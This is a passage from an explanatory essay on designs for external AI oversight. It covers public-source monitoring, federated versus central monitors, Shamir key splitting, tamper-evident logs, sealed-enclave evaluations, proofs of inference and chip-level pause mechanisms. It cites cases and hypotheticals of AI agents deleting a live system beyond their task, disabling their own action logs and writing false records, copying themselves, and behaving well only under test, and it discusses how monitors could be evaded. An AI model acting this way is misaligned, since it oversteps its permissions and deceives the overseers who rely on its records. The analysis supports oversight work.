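All four designs depend on companies or governments handing over information. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked how much outsiders could find out for themselves. They reviewed the research and interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and weapons inspection. They looked for signs that an AI agent had escaped and was gathering resources, or that an agent properly installed by an organisation had gone beyond its job. Their example of the second is a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was supposed to fix a routine bug in December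 2025 but deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

They identified 12 kinds of trace and recommend starting with three methods:

- Collect conversations that users have posted online, and search them for deception or other worrying behaviour. A British research group has already documented hundreds of incidents this way.
- Watch public internet records for AI systems that make unexpected connections or copy themselves to new computers.
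- Compare what a system tells its operators with what it actually does.

A captured regulator can't switch off this kind of monitoring, and a company can't refuse it access. Unlike the sources in the table above, it can also produce evidence that a company never reported.

Monitoring AI systems through public sources is much weaker than official access. Bollinger and colleagues say that public sources alone can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because the most useful evidence is in companies' private logs. Their interviewees had the most confidence in monitoring the traffic that agents send to the few cloud companies that run frontier models. Outsiders can see only part of that traffic, so this method would work far better with the cloud companies' help. An agent running entirely on someone's own computer leaves even fewer traces. Users can also post fake conversations,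 and they are more likely to share strange ones than typical ones.

Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring body with a federated structure, independent of AI companies and of any one country. Charities could pay for it at first, and government AI safety institutes could check its suspicions against private data. Bollinger and colleagues admit that nobody has tested their methods on a confirmed loss of control.

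### One dangerous behaviour at two companies

Suppose agents at two labs start to misbehave in a new way. On long tasks, they sometimes turn off the software that records their actions and then write a false record. An engineer at Lab A notices this at 9 a.m. on Monday, and one at Lab B notices it at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The law gives each lab 24 hours to report it.

In one version of the story, both labs report to a central monitor that can observe, judge and stop their AI systems. In the other, three states have their own monitors under a common agreement. Each monitor keeps its detailed reports private but sends the others a short summary within 12 hours. Any monitor can warn the labs, but two must agree before they restrict a system in all three states.

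| Step | Central monitor | Three state monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A's report arrives | Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Tuesday, 9 a.m., at the first monitor |
| Lab B's report arrives | Wednesday, 9 a.m. | Wednesday, 9 a.m., at the second monitor |
| Someone connects the two and warns all labs | Wednesday, 10 a.m. | Thursday, 9 a.m., after the second monitor's summary arrives overnight |
| Testers reproduce the behaviour | Thursday, 10 a.m. | Friday, 9 a.m., but the first monitor calls it a minor bug and the second calls it dangerous |
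| Both labs must restrict their agents | Thursday, noon | Saturday, noon, after the third monitor's tests agree with the second's |

The central monitor finishes 48 hours sooner. During those two days, agents that falsify their own records stay at work in thousands of companies.

If the central monitor's testers wrongly call the behaviour a minor bug, the case ends on Thursday and the agents keep running. The same mistake by the first state monitor delays the federated system by a day. An official at the central monitor who wants to protect Lab A may be able to close the case quietly, but in the federated system the other two monitors already have the summary. An intruder in the central monitor's computers could read both labs' full reports, while an intruder in one state's computers would get one full report and a summary of the other.

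Neither design helps if Lab A keeps quiet, because Lab B's report then looks like an isolated fault. The best hope is that some of Lab A's customers post their agents' false records online, where an outside group could find them and alert a monitor.

By a rough calculation, the two designs have similar average delays. Suppose the central monitor takes three days when it works but wrongly dismisses the problem 10 percent of the time, and the behaviour then continues for 30 days until a public accident forces someone to act. The average delay is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 30, or 5.7 days. The state monitors take five days when they work. If each also errs 10 percent of the time and a fifth of their mistakes share a cause, at least two of the three are wrong about 3.8 percent of the time. Their average delay is 0.962 × 5 + 0.038 × 30, or about 6 days.

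The states could become faster than the central monitor just by sending their summaries within one hour instead of 12. Someone could then connect the reports on Wednesday morning, which would save most of a day and cut the average delay to about 5.2 days.

Averages are less reassuring, however, when damage happens quickly. The agreement could therefore let any one monitor order a 48-hour pause, which would lapse unless another monitor confirmed it. Under this rule, the second monitor could have paused both agents on Friday morning, and the third monitor's results would have arrived most of a day before the pause lapsed. But one mistaken monitor could also take a harmless product away from its users for two days.

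## Can cryptography stop any one body from acting alone?

A rule that two monitors must agree before stopping an AI system works only while people obey it. An official with the right password could open private files alone, and an intruder could send a stop order in both monitors' names. Cryptography can build the rule into the computers, so that one key does not work without another. Related methods can expose secret changes to a monitor's records, or let a monitor check a company's claim about a model without seeing the model.

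### Splitting a key

A monitor could encrypt its most sensitive records, such as users' conversations, but it would then have to protect the key. Shamir (1979) pointed out in *How to Share a Secret* that a single copy can be lost in a computer failure, while keeping more copies makes theft easier. Sharing access among several people with ordinary locks doesn't help much either. A cabinet that opens only when any six of eleven scientists are present needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

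Shamir proposed a threshold scheme, a cryptographic method that requires a set number of key holders, such as two of three, to approve an action. With a threshold of two, the scheme relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

Suppose the secret key is 7. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 13 becomes 2.

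1. A computer picks a random number from 0 to 10, in this case 3, and forms the line 7 + 3x. The secret is the line's value when x is 0.
2. A court receives the value at x = 1, which is 10. A privacy watchdog receives the value at x = 2, which is 13, or 2 modulo 11. The monitor receives the value at x = 3, which is 16, or 5 modulo 11.
3. Any two of them can recover the secret. The watchdog and the monitor see that the line rises by 3 between their points, from 2 to 5. Going back two steps from the watchdog's point gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

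One share reveals nothing about the secret. A thief who steals the court's share, 10, knows that the line passes through that point, but a secret of 0 would fit if the line rose by 10 at each step, and a secret of 9 would fit if it rose by 1. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one line through that point, and all are equally likely. Real schemes use numbers so large that guessing is hopeless. Neither more computing power nor the weaknesses that AI companies recently found in other kinds of cryptography would help the thief.

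The holders can also replace their shares without changing the secret. The line 7 + 5x gives new shares of 1, 6 and 0. A thief who stole the court's old 10 last year and the watchdog's new 6 this year would get 3 by combining them, instead of the secret, 7.

To read a conversation, an official would have to persuade two of the three holders to combine their shares. Giving each record its own key would be safer, because otherwise one approval would open the whole database.

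The same method could authorise a stop order. Shamir's example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a card with one share of the key, and the signing machine needs three cards to assemble it. The machine then signs the cheque and erases the key. AI companies could set their computers to reject any stop order without a valid joint signature. The machine that briefly holds the whole key is an obvious target, so newer methods let each holder produce part of the signature separately.

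### Who should hold the shares?

In the 1990s, the American government planned to split the keys for the Clipper Chip, its encryption chip for telephones. *Statement of Raymond G. Kammer* (1994), testimony by the deputy director of NIST, describes how the government divided each chip's key into two parts, one for NIST and one for a division of the Treasury. Police with legal authority to tap a call had to obtain both parts.

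Splitting the key between two offices protected callers from a thief or a dishonest clerk in one office, but much less from a president, because both offices answered to him. In answers to Senate questions, NIST said that a government group was considering key holders outside the Cabinet departments.

An AI monitor could easily repeat the mistake. If the Commerce Department, the NSA and the Federal Trade Commission each held a share, the president could dismiss any of their heads who refused to cooperate. A federal agency, a federal court and a state government would be a more independent group.

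Whether one body can act alone also depends on how many shares it holds. Shamir showed that a company could give its president three shares, each vice-president two and other executives one each. If an AI law required two shares for a shutdown and gave two to one minister, that minister could act alone, even if the law listed many other holders.

Requiring everyone's agreement creates a different problem, because one person can then block the result, even by accident. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members study these methods, had to cancel its own online election in November 2025. According to Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, the association had divided the key to the votes among three trustees and required all three shares. One trustee lost his, so nobody could read the result. The association decided to repeat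 the election and require only two shares, which also lets two dishonest trustees decrypt the votes without the third.

| Shares needed | Holders who can be missing | Holders who must collude to misuse the key |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 3 |

Refusing to sign has the same effect as losing a key. Shamir warned that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group. Based on the earlier arithmetic on false alarms and missed dangers, requiring two of three signatures usually seems sensible for stopping a system, but two holders could still block an urgent order. Requiring only one signature for a 48-hour pause, as in the example of the three state monitors, would reduce that risk.

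Splitting a key does not limit what a government can do without the key. Anthropic disabled Fable in June because it received a letter threatening penalties, and the letter needed no digital signature. The law would therefore have to protect companies that ignore orders lacking the required signatures. Officials could also get around the encryption on the monitor's copy of a conversation by demanding the AI company's own copy.

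### False certificates from DigiNotar

A second technique makes abuse visible instead of blocking it. It came into use on the web after a Dutch company's failure showed how much damage one trusted organisation could do.

When a browser connects to Gmail, it checks a certificate to confirm that it has reached Google and not an impostor. The certificate is a file in which a company the browser trusts vouches for the website. Browsers trusted many such companies, and any of them could vouch for any website, so an intruder who broke into the least secure one could impersonate sites that had never been its customers.

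DigiNotar was one of these companies. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the break-in, reported in *Black Tulip* (2012) that an intruder got into DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached its certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and cancelled the false certificates it knew about, but missed one for Google.

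Somebody used that certificate to impersonate Google to roughly 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran, and probably intercepted their messages and passwords. DigiNotar had kept the break-in secret. Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) reports that the company admitted the problem only after someone in Iran posted on a forum about a browser warning.

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a special device, and staff had to activate them with smartcards, but the intruder could still use any key that was already active. An AI monitor would have the same weakness if its key holders left their shares permanently connected for convenience.

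Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more, because DigiNotar generally stored its activity logs on the certificate servers and the intruder had tampered with those logs. As a result, nobody could safely rely on any certificate from those servers, including those DigiNotar had issued for Dutch government services.

### A log that is hard to rewrite

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, lets outsiders look for false certificates themselves. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe how it works:

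1. A certificate company submits each new certificate to a public log.
2. The log's operator returns a signed receipt with the time.
3. Browsers can refuse a certificate that comes without a receipt.
4. Website owners check the log for certificates they never requested.

Such a log doesn't prevent false certificates, but it would have let Google find the DigiNotar one itself, without waiting for a worried user in Iran to report it. If the intruder had kept the certificate out of the log, browsers would have rejected it, making it hard to use.

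The operator could still try to delete an embarrassing entry. A hash tree makes this easy to detect. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one comma in the file changes the hash, and finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible. Suppose an AI log contains four incident reports:

1. The operator calculates the hash of each report.
2. It joins the first two hashes and calculates the hash of the pair, then does the same with the last two.
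3. It joins the two results and calculates one final hash, called the root, which it publishes.

The lab that filed the third report can check that it is still in the log using only the hash of the fourth report and the hash of the first pair. The lab combines these with the hash of its own report and should get the published root. If the operator has changed or removed the third report, the result won't match. In a log of a million reports, the lab would need only 20 hashes.

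The tree can also grow without changing older entries. If three more reports arrive, the operator calculates one hash that covers them and joins it to the old root to make a new root. Anyone who kept the old root can use that hash to confirm that the first four reports haven't changed.

A dishonest operator could still show the lab one version of the log and the public another. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't solve this by itself. Labs, courts and newspapers could catch the operator by comparing the roots they received.

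### What could an AI oversight log record?

Laurie and colleagues note that the same kind of log could hold any data, not just certificates. An AI monitor could publish that an event happened, with a hash, and keep the private details elsewhere.

| Event | What the log could publish | What would stay private |
|---|---|---|
| A lab reports an incident | The lab, the time and a hash of the report | The report |
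| Testers finish a test | A hash of the model, the test's name and the result | The questions and answers |
| An official searches users' conversations | The agency, the time, the legal reason and a hash of the search terms | The names and the conversations |
| The monitor stops a system | The system, the signatories and the expiry date | Evidence that would help an attacker |

A plain hash of someone's name wouldn't keep it private, because a computer could quickly hash every likely name and look for a match. The monitor would have to add a long random number to the name before hashing it, and keep that number secret.

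Such a log would have made it harder for the FBI to hide how often it searched for Americans. Two regulators could also file their findings in it before comparing them, because its entries can't be changed.

Officials would have a reason to use the log only if skipping it had consequences. Certificate companies log their certificates because browsers may reject unlogged ones. AI companies could similarly refuse to hand over a conversation unless the request included a receipt from the log.

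It is harder to find someone who can check the entries. Google knows which certificates it requested, so it can recognise one it didn't, but a reporter can't tell that someone searched for her when her name is hidden in the log. An independent inspector would have to open a random sample of the private records and check that each search had a proper reason.

### Testing a model in a sealed computer

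Labs want to keep unreleased models from outside testers, who want to keep their test questions secret from the labs. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most work on outside access has focused on protecting the labs' secrets, although people have less reason to trust an evaluation if the evaluator's secrets aren't protected too.

Some modern chips have a sealed area, called a secure enclave or trusted execution environment, whose contents even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. A test could work like this:

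1. The lab and the tester agree on a program that will run the test, and both inspect it.
2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed statement of which program it is running.
3. Both sides check the statement. The lab then sends in its encrypted model, and the tester sends in the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as a score.

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, OpenMined, which makes privacy software, describes an early trial it ran with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. They used an Nvidia H100 chip and a set of biology questions. Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in, so the trial tested the method without risking a valuable secret.

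A more realistic trial followed in August 2026, when Google DeepMind (2026) arranged for partners, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the benchmark organisation MLCommons, to test a Gemini Flash Lite model with confidential questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google's security, legal and engineering staff all had to work with the unfamiliar system. That makes it harder for a monitor to test every new release. NIST has also agreed to work with OpenMined on similar evaluations.

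In these trials the lab never sees the questions, which addresses the weakness KPMG exploited when it obtained its inspector's list of audits. But the tester sees only what the program releases. A human tester would normally follow up a strange answer, whereas a sealed test might report it only as one wrong mark out of 500.

Both sides also have to trust the company that made the chip. If a spy stole the manufacturer's signing keys, or a government forced the company to misuse them, a fake enclave could produce a statement that looked genuine. Three monitors that all relied on the same manufacturer would then fail together.

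### Replacing trust in the chip with a proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A lab could publish a commitment to its model (similar to a hash) and later prove to the monitor that this exact model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model.

Many of these proofs turn a long calculation into equations and check them at random points. Two different straight lines can meet at most once. If a lab falsely claimed that two lines were the same, and the monitor compared them at one random point modulo 11, the check would miss the false claim at most one time in 11. With a much larger number in place of 11, it would almost never miss it.

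The monitor can check such a proof quickly, but the lab needs a lot of computing power to make one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) takes nearly 15 minutes. Proving one step of fine-tuning, which is additional training, takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. One of the best systems for proving whole answers handles 86 to 174 tokens a minute on one machine, or very roughly 65 to 130 words.

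Proving times are falling quickly, however. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that needs 40 to 64 times less proving time per parameter and token than zkLLM, an earlier system. Some of the improvement comes from a faster chip, and Sable doesn't yet keep the model secret. FlashProve, another system in the same comparison, keeps the model secret and takes about 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter and token.

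If that rate held for a model that uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token, proving a 1,000-token answer would take 56 seconds. A company that gave a billion such answers a day would need about 650,000 chips just to prove them. This estimate may be too high, since *zkLLMPoT* (2026) found that making a model 104 times larger increased proving time only 8.3 times. Even so, proving every answer would be very expensive.

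A monitor could instead ask for proof of one answer in 10,000, which would take about 65 chips. The lab would have to log a hash of every answer before it learned which ones the monitor had chosen. If the lab had secretly used a less safe model for 0.1 percent of its answers, the sample would contain about 100 of them. Sampling would be a good way to catch a lab that swapped models, but it would almost certainly miss one person's dangerous conversation.

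*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method that checks only part of the calculation. The lab puts the model's intermediate results in a hash tree and reveals those along one path. Committing to the whole calculation takes 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove an answer from a model with 7 billion parameters. But the proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and the checker sees some of the model's parameters. Checking one path can also miss an error elsewhere in the calculation.

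### Chips that need three signatures a week

Some proposals would put these methods into the chips that run AI. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests a way to pause AI worldwide. He would prefer to make people legally liable for the harm their AI systems cause, but if that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

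Each industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that let it run only if it received a new signature every week from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not keep one country's chips running while stopping another's.

This all-or-nothing design is meant to stop governments from exempting their armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. Nobody could use the signatures to stop one company's chips while its rivals' kept running, though a government could still threaten that company by letter, as in the Fable case. The scheme could help against a single dangerous model only if the world was willing to stop hospitals' and banks' AI systems as well.

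Buterin's rule also reverses the usual effect of a veto. All three holders must sign to keep the chips running, so any one of them can cause a stop by refusing, losing a key or suffering a long outage. If all three had to sign a stop order instead, any one of them could prevent a stop. If each body had a 1 percent chance a year of failing to sign, the chance of an accidental shutdown would be about 3 percent a year. Requiring only two of the three signatures would make accidents much rarer, but stopping the chips would then take two refusals.

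A thief who wanted to keep chips running during a pause would need the key of every body that was refusing to sign. That would mean stealing three keys if all three refused, a big improvement on a licensing office with one key, but only one if a single body refused. The pause would also be slow to take effect. If a danger appeared at a random moment, the chips would run for another three and a half days on average before their signatures expired. That might be quick enough for a year-long slowdown, but not for stopping an agent that is copying itself over a weekend.

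Buterin sees the idea as a stopgap. He deliberately excludes consumer devices, and a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years, so the pause would gradually stop covering dangerous systems.

### Guarantees built into the hardware

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more selective system called FlexHEG. FlexHEG would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the system would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

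The second processor could sign a statement that a company had used less than a set amount of computing power to train a model, without revealing the exact amount. It could also confirm roughly where a chip was, or let a model run only on approved chips with its safeguards in place. In a stricter version, it would block work that broke the rules, and changing the rules would require signatures from several states.

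| | Buterin's chips | FlexHEG that only verifies | FlexHEG that enforces rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the chip does | Runs only with three new signatures | Signs statements about its work | Blocks work that breaks the rules |
| Could it stop one company? | No | Not by itself | Yes, if enough states approve such a rule |
| Who could stop every chip? | Any one signatory | Nobody, unless chips need regular updates | Enough states to approve a ban, or to block a required update |

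The last row matters because Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could stop working unless they installed an update regularly, such as every three months. The updates would let engineers fix security flaws, including signature methods that AI had learned to break. But anyone who could delay an update could also stop the chips.

Petrie and colleagues admit that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main safeguard is to require approval from several major states, which would make it hard for one government to pursue its own political aims. This safeguard would work less well against aims the states shared, such as keeping powerful AI away from smaller countries or dissidents.

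They worry less about chips that only verify, because determined governments can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. This slightly understates the risk, because a government whose surveillance is slow and expensive may do much more of it once every chip produces signed reports.

Nvidia's dominance in AI chips could also make it a single point of failure. A hidden flaw in the second processor could let one state evade rules that bind everyone else. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the design, monitoring the factories and taking apart a random sample of components to check that they match it. Rival states might accept this more readily than a promise from Nvidia, but they would still have to trust each other's inspectors.

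States that can make their own chips could also leave the agreement by producing ones without the extra processor. In a simple model, Petrie and colleagues find that states would tend to stay if cheating gave them at most a 75 percent chance of winning the AI race, an uncontrolled race had at least a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and winning was not much more than 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. At those limits, if losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, cheating is worth roughly 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is almost the same as the value of 1 for staying. A government that was more confident of winning, or less worried about catastrophe, would have reason to leave.

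No such system exists yet. Petrie and colleagues think some version is feasible but could take several years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls FlexHEG conceptual and recommends working at the same time on simpler controls, including offline licences, which again raise the dispute over kill switches.

### What if the data is false from the start?

Cryptography can show that nobody has changed a report since it entered the log, but not that the report was true. Gujarat's auditors could have signed and logged all their false pollution readings. Cryptography also can't reveal an incident that a lab never recorded.

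Sealed tests have a similar gap, since a lab could submit a well-behaved model and sell a different one. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that secure hardware run the test and publish a signed result in a public registry, so that users could check that the model answering them was the one that passed. This would help with public products, but not with a model that a lab used internally and never registered. It also wouldn't help if the model detected the test and behaved well only during it.

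Even a chip that reports its calculations with perfect accuracy reveals little about what people intend to do with the results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system that looks for weaknesses in software. The calculation can be the same whether the user plans to fix the weaknesses or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues would therefore combine chip-based checks with inspections, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers.

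A tamper-evident log would make those whistleblowers more useful. If an employee came forward with the original test results, investigators could compare them with the lab's logged report, and the lab could not claim that it had sent the monitor something else.
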